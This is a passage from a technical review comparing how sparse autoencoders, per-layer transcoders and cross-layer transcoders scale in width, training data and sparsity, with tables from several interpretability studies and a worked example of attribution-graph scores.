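Two changes reduced the number of dead latents the most. The first is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the same direction it writes. The second is an auxiliary loss that, at each step, trains the dead latents closest to firing, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the live latents. This gives those dead latents a gradient and adds only about 10% to training compute. With either change, the number of dead latents rises sharply early in training and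 then generally declines, so stopping a run early can leave more of them dead. The 16-million-latent dictionary on GPT-4, trained with both changes, ended with 7% of its latents dead.

The ablation used TopK throughout, so the activation function cannot explain why 90% of latents died. If every latent were alive at 2^15 latents and only 10% at 2^21, the GPT-2 small scaling exponent would appear to be 0.12 instead of 0.26. By the same calculation, having 7% of latents dead at 2^24 lowers the exponent by only about 1%. Comparing TopK dictionaries trained with remedies for dead latents to ReLU dictionaries trained without them would therefore show a steeper slope for TopK even if the two activation functions were equally good.

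### Did the ReLU baselines get the same help?

Gao and colleagues trained the designs differently. They used the auxiliary loss for TopK. For the ReLU, Gated and ProLU dictionaries, they reset dead latents four times during training on GPT-2 small, while on GPT-4 they instead gradually increased the L1 penalty over the first 5% of training. They initialized all the designs with encoder directions parallel to their decoder directions.

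The baselines ended up with about as few dead latents as TopK, or fewer. The live fraction would have to fall by about a third over a tenfold increase in width to lower an exponent of 0.12 by 0.02, and the reported counts don't suggest such a fall. In the sparsest Pythia group of SAEBench, the live fraction also fell no faster for ReLU than for TopK. Dead latents are therefore a poor explanation for the difference between ReLU and TopK at tens of thousands of latents, although they explain flat curves at millions of latents well.

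Using the same remedy for dead latents in every design would not necessarily be fairer, because a remedy that suits one design may not suit another. In an early research note, Anthropic described "ghost gradients", a forerunner of the auxiliary loss. They greatly improved dictionaries on one-layer language models but made little difference on larger ones. Latents also die for different reasons in different designs. Anthropic thinks many latents in its early ReLU dictionaries died because the L1 penalty weakened them whenever they fired, before they had found a useful direction to write. TopK has no such penalty, but a latent that never ranks among the k largest gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss.

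### A fixed token budget penalises wide dictionaries

Wider dictionaries need more tokens to converge, so in a sweep with a fixed token budget, dictionaries beyond some width don't converge. Gao and colleagues measured that the number of tokens needed grows as n^0.6 to n^0.65, where n is the dictionary width. At those rates, ten times as many tokens would let dictionaries 35 to 46 times wider converge.

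Gao and colleagues point out that this sublinear growth can't continue forever, because the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero. At the GPT-4 rate, going from 2^15 to 2^24 latents at fixed k leaves the average latent with a ninth as many activations during training. They measured these rates only for TopK. If ReLU or JumpReLU dictionaries need more tokens, or if the number they need grows faster with width, training all three on the same token budget would flatten their curves more than TopK's.

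In the BatchTopK runs by Koriagin and colleagues, shortening training raised the error more for wider dictionaries. Cutting the training tokens from 1.28 billion to 128 million raised it by 4% at 16k latents, 6% at 32k, 13% at 64k and 17% at 128k.

Their fitted law misses most of this. It adds separate terms for limited width and limited data, so when every activation is fresh, short training costs the same amount of error at every width:

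```
FVU = 0.24 + 0.328 × D^(−0.486) + 0.440 × N^(−0.477)
```

The coefficients match the measurements if D is the width in thousands of latents and N is the number of tokens in millions. Between 16k and 128k latents, the law gives a slope of about 0.08 at both 128 million and 1.28 billion tokens, while the measured slopes are 0.05 and 0.10 respectively. The law's errors are largest at the smallest token count and, at the largest token count, for the narrowest and widest dictionaries. When Koriagin and colleagues fitted the law without the 128k dictionaries, it predicted them well at 1.28 billion tokens but less well at smaller token counts. Extrapolating from small, well-trained dictionaries is therefore unsafe if the large one will be trained on the same number of tokens.

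The learning rate may add to the problem. Gao and colleagues found that the highest rate at which training converges shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the dictionary size, so it is 2.8 times lower for a dictionary eight times as wide. Koriagin and colleagues used the same peak rate, 3 × 10^(−4), at all widths. They didn't test whether a lower rate would have helped the widest dictionaries, so some of the 17% may be a tuning problem that more tokens would only partly fix.

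### Repeated data

Storing activations takes a lot of disk space, so researchers often store a limited number and train on them repeatedly. A long training run can therefore contain little variety. Koriagin and colleagues mainly studied this repetition. They held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied the fraction that was unique from 1 down to 1/128.

Training on too few unique activations nearly removes the benefit of a wider dictionary. With 128 million training tokens drawn from 1 million unique activations, error fell from 0.420 at 16k latents to 0.414 at 64k, an exponent of 0.01. With 128 million fresh activations, the exponent over the same widths was 0.05.

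The buffer a dictionary needs also grows with its width. At 1.28 billion tokens, a 16k dictionary needed 20 million unique activations to come within 0.005 of its best explained variance, and a 128k dictionary needed 160 million. This suggests that the required buffer grows roughly in proportion to width, though each buffer size tested was double the previous one, so the exponent could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3. Wider dictionaries also gain less from repeated data. In the fitted law, old data stays useful for about 24 repeats at 16k latents and about 8 at 128k.

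### Does the need for data depend on the design?

Koriagin and colleagues compared three designs at one width, 32k latents, with 640 million training tokens.

| Design | L0 | Best explained variance | Unique activations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 32 on average | 0.680 | 40 million |
| TopK | 32 | 0.681 | 40 million |
| JumpReLU | about 100 | 0.763 | 40 million |

The equal thresholds are evidence against a large difference in how much variety the designs need, but they can't rule out a difference of somewhat less than a factor of two, since the next smaller buffer had 20 million activations. JumpReLU also ran with about three times as many active latents, which could hide or create a difference. All these runs used the same width and total number of tokens, so the experiment can't show whether one design needs longer training or whether its needs grow faster with width.

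*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* covers more designs and language models than the first study. It trains ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK dictionaries at two widths on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, and only at the larger width on Qwen3-8B. It compares runs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference runs on 500 million.

The training description is inconsistent. It specifies the same number of optimisation steps at every budget, but also that each selected activation is used once. With batches of 2,048, one pass over 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for 500 million. It is therefore unclear whether the small runs differ from the reference runs only in the variety of their activations or also in training length.

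The paper concludes that reconstruction often approaches the 500-million-token level with far less data. It measures reconstruction by the share of loss recovered, which makes large differences look small. For the ReLU dictionary with 16,384 latents and the weakest penalty on Gemma, the share is 0.993 with 5 million activations and 0.995 with 500 million. The unrecovered share is therefore about 40% higher with less data (0.7% compared with 0.5%), although rounding makes this ratio imprecise. The smaller run also had more active latents (1,400 compared with 1,290), which probably improved its result.

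The clearest difference between designs is in whether training finds the same latents again. The paper matches each latent in a small-data dictionary to one in the reference and counts it as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions are close to the partner's (a cosine similarity above 0.7). On Gemma, the shares were:

| Activations | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
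| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

ReLU dictionaries seem to settle on their latents with less data, but the study did not match the designs in sparsity. BatchTopK had 80 or 160 active latents per token, while the 16,384-latent ReLU dictionaries with the two weakest penalties had more than 900. The dictionaries may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that the paper prints, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely if the two runs had started from different weights. Some of the agreement may therefore come from directions that moved little during training, and ReLU's directions may have moved less.

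Neither study finds that one design's error curve flattens faster than another's when training data is limited. However, the studies could not have detected a moderate difference, because that requires training each design at several widths and token budgets and comparing the designs at equal L0.

### Why L0 drifts under a penalty

TopK fixes L0, whereas a sparsity penalty fixes only how much latent activity adds to the loss. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, a latent that has its own direction and a feature of strength s fires when s > λ/2. With an L0 penalty of weight λ, it fires when s² > λ. Neither threshold depends on the dictionary width n, so if a wider dictionary has latents for additional features, those latents will fire too.

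The discrete-feature model of Michaud and colleagues gives the shape of the drift in L0, although they don't use it for this purpose. If each latent captures one feature, L0 is the sum of the frequencies of all the captured features, and it approaches a ceiling with a gap that shrinks as n^(−α). In SAEBench, the sparsest ReLU group on Pythia-160M had L0 values of 44, 55 and 59 at three widths, each four times the previous one. With α = 0.5 and a ceiling of 64, the model gives 44, 54 and 59. This is a weak test, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit most sets of three points that level off.

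Longer training moves L0 in the opposite direction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the L0 of the ReLU dictionary described above fell by 8% between 5 million and 500 million training activations, with the same penalty weight. An undertrained wide dictionary may therefore have extra active latents that reduce its error and hide part of its undertraining on a plot of error against width.

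The form of the penalty matters as well as its weight. Anthropic kept a ReLU autoencoder but replaced the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off and so barely shrinks strong activations. The new dictionaries recovered more of the language model's loss at the same L0, often by a wide margin, so part of ReLU's usual disadvantage comes from the L1 penalty rather than the activation function. But many latents fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens, and they were much harder to interpret. Anthropic set the method aside and did not report how the gain changed with width.

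### What a target L0 can fix

One solution is to penalise the distance between the measured L0 and a chosen target. The JumpReLU dictionaries in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* use targets of 80 and 160 with the same penalty weight at both widths. This avoids a separate search for the right weight at each width and removes most of the drift in L0 that makes penalty-trained dictionaries hard to compare.

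For JumpReLU, adjusting the penalty to hold L0 constant doesn't directly cause shrinkage, because an L0 penalty doesn't depend on how strongly a latent fires. For ReLU, holding L0 constant as width grows requires a stronger L1 penalty, and the extra shrinkage may flatten the curve. Tuning can't remove that part of the slope difference while the L1 penalty stays, so the design causes it if the L1 penalty counts as part of the design.

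A dictionary can meet its L0 target even if that target is wrong for the data. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built synthetic data from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. When they varied the penalty weight of JumpReLU dictionaries, L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of weights. A penalty can thus let L0 settle near the number of features active in the data, whereas TopK or a strict target can force it lower.

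When L0 is forced too low, mixing correlated features into the same latents can give a lower squared error than representing the true features. With five active latents per input, a trained BatchTopK dictionary that mixed features this way had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary built from the true features. Dictionaries whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the true features, but those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

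Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can only estimate the right L0 for real language models. Their measure of mixing and probing for known concepts both suggest about 200 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the scaling comparisons between designs use an L0 between 20 and 130, where a lower error may partly reflect more effective mixing. No published sweep has tested whether the benefit of mixing grows with width or differs between ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU.

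## Autoencoders and transcoders trained on the same MLP

The studies that compare the errors of transcoders and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use SAEs trained on the output of an MLP block, which is also what the transcoders predict. Plain transcoders have lower error than the SAEs in some comparisons and higher error in others, and the difference is usually modest. Skip transcoders, which add a linear shortcut from input to output, have lower error than the SAEs in almost every reported case.

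Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gemma Scope* that most work on recent language models uses a different kind of SAE, trained on the residual stream at a single layer. No study published by October 2026 appears to compare the errors of these SAEs and transcoders at equal numbers of latents, so it is only an inference from the results that transcoders are also better per latent than residual-stream SAEs.

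### Why residual-stream autoencoders are hard to compare

The two kinds of dictionary differ in their targets and in how much damage they do when their output replaces the original. Lieberum and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was roughly comparable at all three sites, but the residual-stream SAEs consistently raised the language model's loss more. They think this is because one block's output is only a small part of the stream. If an MLP's output has a twentieth of the stream's variance, an SAE trained on that output disturbs the stream only a twentieth as much as an SAE with the same FVU trained on the stream itself.

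An SAE on an MLP's output therefore increases the loss less than a residual-stream SAE with the same architecture and training. If a transcoder also beat the residual-stream SAE, the difference could come entirely from the choice of site, so it wouldn't show that predicting an output is better than reconstructing it.

The meaning of "equal latents" is also unclear. A residual-stream SAE at layer 12 has to represent everything in the stream so far, while a transcoder at layer 12 represents the contribution of one MLP, so giving both the same width favours the transcoder. Splitting that number of latents among the transcoders for all the earlier MLPs would favour the SAE, and those transcoders would still leave out the attention blocks.

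Paulo and colleagues add the identity matrix to a skip transcoder to make a "residual stream transcoder", but this doesn't remove the problem. The identity matrix passes the incoming stream through exactly without using any latents, while a residual-stream SAE has to encode that stream with its k active latents.

Paulo and colleagues recommend considering transcoders instead of residual-stream SAEs when training several dictionaries on a model. Citing work by Balagansky and colleagues, they argue that residual-stream SAEs at neighbouring layers learn very similar latents, which wastes much of the training compute, while dictionaries on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones. This is a reasonable argument about how to allocate compute across layers, but it isn't evidence about error per latent.

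The closest thing to a direct comparison is a small test by Dunefsky and colleagues on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, which compared a transcoder with an SAE trained on the MLP's input. In the Pythia models, that input is the residual stream after a normalization step. The transcoder had an average L0 of 44 and the SAE 48, and the language model's loss was 3.35 nats with the transcoder inserted and 3.36 with the SAE. If the SAE's reconstruction replaced only the MLP's input, its error would have reached the rest of the model only through the MLP's output, as the transcoder's did. The two losses would then be comparable, and the dictionaries practically tied. But Dunefsky and colleagues chose this pair because the two had similar loss and L0, so the tie is weak evidence about which design is better in general.

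They then looked at 50 random latents from each dictionary without knowing which was which:

| Rating | Transcoder | SAE on MLP input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With samples this small, a difference of 3 in 50 could easily be chance. The dictionaries differed more in how many of their interpretable latents fired on a particular token whatever the context, with 16 for the SAE and 6 for the transcoder. That leaves 22 SAE latents and 35 transcoder latents with a recognisable pattern that depends on context. This hints that the transcoder objective favours latents that do some computation, but it comes from one layer and one pair of dictionaries.

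### ReLU transcoders match or beat autoencoders

In their main experiment, Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. They trained both with a ReLU and an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using several penalty weights for each. They then inserted each dictionary into the language model and measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. At a given L0, the loss with transcoders was equal to or lower than the loss with SAEs on all three models.

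For their purposes a tie was enough, because transcoders make it easier to trace how latents affect one another. The direct effect of latent i in one transcoder on the input to latent j in a later one, at the same token, is

```
z_i × (d_i · e_j)
```

where z_i is the activation of latent i, d_i is the direction it writes and e_j is the direction that latent j detects. (They treat the normalization before each MLP as multiplication by a constant.) Only z_i depends on the text. The product d_i · e_j comes from the weights, so it applies to every input. Between two SAE latents on either side of an MLP, the signal passes through the original neurons, and the strength of the connection changes from one input to the next. A researcher might find that a latent for Polish surnames activates some later latent on one prompt, and still not know whether English surnames would do the same.

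The gap between transcoders and SAEs seemed to widen on the larger language models, but this doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size, because model size, dictionary width and probably distance from convergence all changed together. The width was always 32 times the model's dimension, so the dictionaries grew from 24,576 to 32,768 to 65,536 latents. The training length stayed at 60 million tokens, less than half of the shortest run in the BatchTopK sweep by Koriagin and colleagues, where short training already hurt wide dictionaries the most. The widest dictionaries here were therefore probably the furthest from convergence.

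Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and, to save compute, used the same rate for the SAEs. This may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage, and they acknowledge that the SAEs might have come out ahead with better settings.

*DifFRACT* reports a similar result for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], which processes the image and the text prompt in separate streams, each with its own MLPs. It trains transcoders and SAEs on six of these MLPs, one from each stream at three depths. Each MLP gets three transcoders and three SAEs, again with a ReLU, at increasing L1 penalties. At matched L0, the transcoders' normalized error was comparable to the SAEs' or modestly lower on all six MLPs.

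This comparison is better controlled than the one on language models because the two designs share their architecture and training setup. Both also receive the number of the current denoising step. Without it, the text-stream transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active latents, so leaving it out could have changed the ranking. The comparison measures only squared error, not whether the transcoders preserve the final image better than the SAEs do.

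### Plain transcoders fall behind with JumpReLU and TopK

Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Gemma 2 2B. They trained one set of JumpReLU transcoders, with 16,384 latents each, on MLPs throughout the model. At a fixed L0, these raised the loss more than SAEs on the same MLPs' outputs. Lieberum and colleagues list four possible reasons:

- Transcoders may scale less well than SAEs to larger models or newer architectures.
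- JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders.
- Other recent improvements in training may also favour SAEs.
- There may be a mistake in their transcoders or in the SAEs of Dunefsky and colleagues.

Paulo and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on a much smaller model, using 8 billion tokens for each, and the ranking was the same. The table shows the percentage increase in the language model's loss when each dictionary replaces an MLP.

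| Language model | Latents | k | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder does worse than the SAE at both values of k, but the k = 64 result is suspicious. Doubling the number of active latents from 32 to 64 lowered the loss increase by 28% for the SAE and 19% for the skip transcoder, but raised it by 19% for the plain transcoder. A transcoder with 64 active latents can do anything that one with 32 can, so something probably went wrong in training, and the large gap at k = 64 is weak evidence against the plain transcoder.

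Results for individual layers give better evidence. The table converts the variance explained in Pythia-160M to FVU.

| Layer | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.241 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| 6 | 0.190 | 0.222 | 0.135 |
| 8 | 0.122 | 0.148 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.156 | 0.112 |

On this model, the plain transcoder does slightly worse than the SAE. The two tie at layer 0, but at each later layer the transcoder's error is 7% to 21% higher, and its loss increase is also higher.

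### Why the rankings differ

The four studies line up by activation function:

| Study | Subject model | Activation function | Measure | Plain transcoder against MLP-output SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | ReLU with L1 | loss increase | equal or better |
| *DifFRACT* | FLUX.1[schnell] | ReLU with L1 | FVU | equal or modestly better |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | loss increase | worse |
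| Paulo and colleagues | Pythia-160M | TopK | loss increase, FVU | worse |

Four studies are too few to establish a rule, but they weaken some of the explanations. The choice of measure can't explain why the studies disagree, since both rankings have been found with loss increase and with FVU. A coding mistake is less likely to be the full explanation, since each ranking has appeared in two separate projects.

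The language model's age and size don't explain the whole split well either. Pythia models appear on both sides, and the transcoders lost on the smallest of them. Gemma may still be harder for transcoders than the other language models. Each neuron in its MLPs multiplies two different values computed from the input, and a single latent can only approximate the result. In Gemma 3 4B, which has the same kind of MLP, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a strongly active neuron responds to one of two nearly perpendicular directions, depending on the sign of its activation. Transcoders with 262,000 latents typically used two latents for each neuron they matched. Gemma 2 also normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the SAEs were trained on the normalized output. If the transcoders had the same target, they had to learn the normalization too.

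The activation function could matter because SAEs and transcoders have different inputs. An SAE's input is the MLP output it has to reconstruct, but a transcoder has the advantage of receiving the same input as the neurons. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write into a 768-dimensional space, so their output directions overlap, and an SAE has to infer from their sum which neurons were active. A transcoder latent can copy a neuron's input weights and directly detect what that neuron detects. In *Sparse Transformer*, where the MLP consists of sparse units with known directions, transcoders beat MLP-output SAEs at every sparsity setting.

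Overlapping outputs give SAE latents many small, spurious activations. JumpReLU and TopK can remove these without the shrinkage that comes with a ReLU, so they should help an SAE more than a transcoder. This mechanism is plausible and would explain the pattern in the table, but nobody has tested it.

Differences in training are at least as plausible an explanation. One remedy for dead latents that Gao and colleagues tested is to start each latent with the same direction in its encoder and decoder. This makes sense for an SAE, whose input and output lie in the same space, but much less sense for a transcoder. Lieberum and colleagues used it in their SAEs but not in their transcoders. They also subtracted a learned bias from the input only in the SAEs. If these differences caused more transcoder latents to die, the transcoders were in effect narrower. By contrast, Dunefsky and colleagues used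 no remedies for dead latents in either design and chose a learning rate that suited transcoders.

An experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations by training both designs on the same MLPs, with ReLU and with TopK, tuning the learning rate for each combination, and reporting the number of live latents.

### What the linear shortcut contributes

At k = 32 on Pythia-160M, adding the skip connection lowers the transcoder's loss increase from 1.23% to 0.73%. Without it, the transcoder increases loss more than the SAE does, so the skip transcoder's entire advantage over the SAE comes from the skip connection. In the table of errors by layer, the skip connection reduces the transcoder's FVU by 24% to 51% from layer 2 onward.

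Paulo and colleagues explain why adding the skip connection W_skip can help so much. For a fixed set of k active latents, a transcoder is a linear map whose output can vary in at most k directions. The MLP it imitates usually responds to changes in its input along many more directions. In Pythia-160M, W_skip can supply up to 768 of them.

The skip connection adds few parameters and doesn't count toward width or L0. Its matrix, W_skip, has 768 × 768 weights, the same number as 384 latents, or about 1% of the dictionary. If a transcoder's error fell as a power law in dictionary size with an exponent of 0.16, a plain transcoder would need between 5 and 90 times as many latents to achieve the same reductions in FVU. The exponent comes from SAEs and may be wrong for transcoders, but the calculation shows how misleading it can be to call a skip transcoder better "per latent" when much of the improvement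 comes from the skip connection, which has no latents.

Using the shortcut to improve results is fair if the goal is an accurate replacement for an MLP. But if the goal is to explain the MLP as a few active units, the shortcut leaves part of the computation in a dense matrix that acts on every token. Paulo and colleagues don't expect this to interfere with circuit tracing, since other methods already handle linear paths, but they did not run that analysis. They also leave interpreting the matrix to future work.

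The SAE can't have the same shortcut, because a linear path from its own input would copy the target. A fairer control would predict the MLP's output linearly from the MLP's input and train the SAE only on what remains, so that both designs start with the linear part already accounted for. The comparison by Paulo and colleagues doesn't include this control, so it can't show whether a skip transcoder's latents model the nonlinear part any better than an SAE's would.

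The most impressive result, on Gemma 2 2B, also has a weak baseline. The SAE explains only 17% to 22% of the variance at the four layers tested, even though it has 131,072 latents and its input is the same activation it has to reconstruct. The skip transcoder explains 67% to 82%. SAEs of the same width on Llama 3.2 1B explain 58% to 93%, so the Gemma SAEs may have trained badly, or a few directions with very large variance may dominate the score. The threefold difference in loss increase between the SAE and the skip transcoder on Gemma is therefore probably not typical.

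On Llama, a lower FVU doesn't always come with a lower loss. At layers 12 and 14, the skip transcoder's FVU is 20% and 16% below the SAE's, but both designs raise the loss by 2.0%. These losses are rounded to steps of half a percentage point, which could hide a moderate difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a clearer case in Gemma 3 4B, where adding a skip connection to their pruned MLPs reduced the FVU further but did not improve the KL divergence. A linear path can evidently improve reconstruction in directions that later layers hardly use. On Pythia-160M, however, the skip connection clearly lowered the loss as well as the FVU.

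### Does the gap change with width?

Paulo and colleagues plot loss increase against interpretability for dictionaries with 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 latents, with k set to 32, 64 or 128 (except k = 128 at 65,536 latents). At every width, skip transcoders increase loss less and are more interpretable than plain transcoders and SAEs. Paulo and colleagues don't fit a scaling curve or say whether the gap grows or shrinks with width.

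Even exact values would be weak evidence about how the exponents differ, because the widths span only a factor of four. Over that range, a difference of 0.03 between two exponents changes the ratio of the errors by 4%. A single training run can be off by much more than that, as the unexplained 19% rise in the plain transcoder's loss increase shows. These dictionaries also had no auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, so any slope might partly reflect how many latents died at each width.

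The earlier table of loss increases also covers three widths, but it can't fill the gap because the language model changes along with the width. The skip transcoder's loss increase is 66% of the SAE's at 32,768 latents and k = 32, 88% at 65,536, and either 67% or 33% at 131,072, depending on the language model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the one wide sweep of transcoders on a single MLP. They trained TopK transcoders with k = 64 on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, at widths from about 32,000 to a million. At each width, they counted how many latents had a close match in a second transcoder that differed only in its random seed. The sweep does not track error and has no matching SAEs.

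| Latents | With a match in another seed | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 30% | 30% |
| 65k | 13,000 | 20% | 25% |
| 128k | 16,500 | 13% | 22% |
| 256k | 20,400 | 8% | 20% |
| 1M | 22,000 | 2% | 14% |

A dictionary 32 times as wide has only about twice as many reproducible latents. Many of these correspond to individual neurons of the original MLP. The share of neurons that at least one latent matches rises from 78% to 93% at 256k latents and then stops rising. Any reduction in error from the extra width must therefore come largely from latents that another training run would not find in the same form. These latents could still be useful, since a concept can have several equally good decompositions. But their instability makes comparisons of error per latent harder to interpret at large widths. Knowing whether SAEs trained on the same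 MLP are more stable would require counting their reproducible latents too.

### The interpretability advantage may come from the input

One clear advantage of plain transcoders over MLP-output SAEs is that their latents are easier to interpret. Paulo and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a description of each latent from examples of text that activate it. The same model then used the description in two tests on other text. In the detection test, it predicts whether an example activates the latent, and in the fuzzing test, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it. Guessing would score about 50%.

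| Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents, k = 32 | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Detection | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |

The plain transcoder, which has no skip connection, achieves almost all of the skip transcoder's improvement over the SAE in fuzzing and most of it in detection. However, it increases loss slightly more than the SAE does, and only the skip transcoder increases it less. On the other three language models, skip transcoders score between 4 and 11 points higher than SAEs on both fuzzing and detection. Descriptions of transcoder latents are also more accurate for weak activations, where SAE latents tend to respond to less consistent material.

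These tests depend only on when a latent fires, which is determined by its encoder and the encoder's input. The transcoders encoded the MLP's input and the SAEs encoded its output, so they differed in input as well as objective. When Dunefsky and colleagues trained both to encode the MLP's input, people judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents interpretable. That test is too small to rule out a difference of ten percentage points, and it used ReLU dictionaries and human judges. Still, it raises the possibility that much of the advantage Paulo and colleagues found for transcoders comes from encoding the MLP's input. A residual-stream SAE encodes nearly the same vector, so it might share that advantage.

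Other measures don't favour transcoders consistently. In sparse probing, skip transcoders lead by three to five points at layers 8 and 10 of Pythia-160M, but SAEs lead by about four points at layers 14 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of these leads are close to the 3.5-point noise threshold for one-latent probing in Chanin's audit. The absorption scores are even noisier. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M they are 8 ± 16 for the SAE and 31 ± 26 for the skip transcoder (lower is better), and the order reverses at other layers.

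The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run on Gemma 2 2B, for which Lieberum and colleagues released both residual-stream SAEs and transcoders. Comparing their automated interpretability scores at equal width and L0 would show whether the interpretability advantage holds when the SAE reads the residual stream. Comparing error would take more care. One option is to train an SAE on the MLP's input, run the original MLP on the SAE's reconstruction, and measure the error in the MLP's output, which a transcoder also predicts.

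## Size sweeps of per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

Circuit tracing, the main use of transcoders, needs dictionaries for all of a model's MLPs at once. Errors at one layer then reach the dictionaries at later layers, so comparing designs requires measures of the whole model as well as the error on each MLP. The two main options are a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents also write to later layers.

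In the language model comparisons described below, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally do better than per-layer transcoders (PLTs). But a CLT latent has several times as many parameters as a PLT latent, and no study published by October 2026 appears to fit a scaling curve to both designs. The evidence therefore supports an offset in favour of CLTs, but doesn't show whether their scaling exponents differ.

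### Attribution graphs and their scores

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use four kinds of node:

- the embedding of each token in the prompt
- each latent that is active at each token
- an error node for each layer and token, which stands for the part of the MLP output that the dictionary missed
- the output logit, the score that the model gives to the token it predicts

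Each edge is the direct linear effect of one node on another. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains them. Every path traced back from the output therefore ends at a prompt token or an error node.

Two scores measure how much of this graph the latents explain. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling so that the edges into each node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence of one node on another is the total strength of all paths between them. If Â is the matrix of rescaled edges, the matrix of influences is

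```
B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)^(−1) − I
```

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's embeddings. The rest comes from error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1.

Suppose that three nodes lead to an output: one token, one latent and one error node.

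```
input to the latent:  0.6 from the token, 0.4 from the error
input to the output:  0.7 from the latent, 0.1 from the token, 0.2 from the error

replacement  = 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52
completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.7) = 0.72
```

The replacement score is lower because it counts only paths that avoid errors all the way back to the prompt. If every node gets a fraction c of its input from non-error nodes, a path of m edges keeps about c^m of its strength. Long paths therefore lower the score even when each step is accurate.

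The absolute values also raise the score when latents' contributions cancel each other. Suppose two latents contribute +3 and −2 to a node and an error contributes +1. The latents and the error each have a net effect of 1, but the latents get 5/6 of the score. More active latents allow more of this cancellation, so a dictionary that has them can score higher without a lower reconstruction error. Scores, like errors, should therefore be compared at equal L0.

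### CLTs with up to 30 million latents

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The CLTs had between 300,000 and 10 million latents across all layers for the research model, and between 300,000 and 30 million for Haiku. The table describes the largest CLT for each model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents over all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
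| Normalized error, averaged over layers | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 over all layers | 88 | 235 |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

The Haiku CLT has nearly twice the error of the other CLT, despite having three times as many latents and a higher L0. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error, although the two CLTs were also trained on different data.

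These sweeps cover a 33-fold and a 100-fold range of sizes, far wider than in most comparisons of autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues plot the results but don't fit an exponent. On the 18-layer model, they kept the sparsity penalty constant, and the error fell at a roughly fixed L0. On Haiku, they had to raise the penalty for larger CLTs, and both error and L0 fell, so a slope fitted to the Haiku errors would understate the benefit of size at equal L0. On both models, larger CLTs also trained for longer, with the number of steps growing slightly more slowly than the number of latents.

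They also ran the model with a dictionary replacing every MLP and no error correction. With the largest CLT, the 18-layer model predicts the same top token as the original model on 50% of prompts. To exclude easy cases, they used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement rises with dictionary size and is higher for CLTs than for PLTs.

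This test is hard for both designs because they were trained on the original model's activations but have to run on activations that already contain their own errors. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls this the error-propagating setting and distinguishes it from a clean-input setting, in which each encoder reads the original residual stream. A dictionary could do well on clean inputs and badly when errors propagate, so a scaling curve for one setting may not hold for the other.

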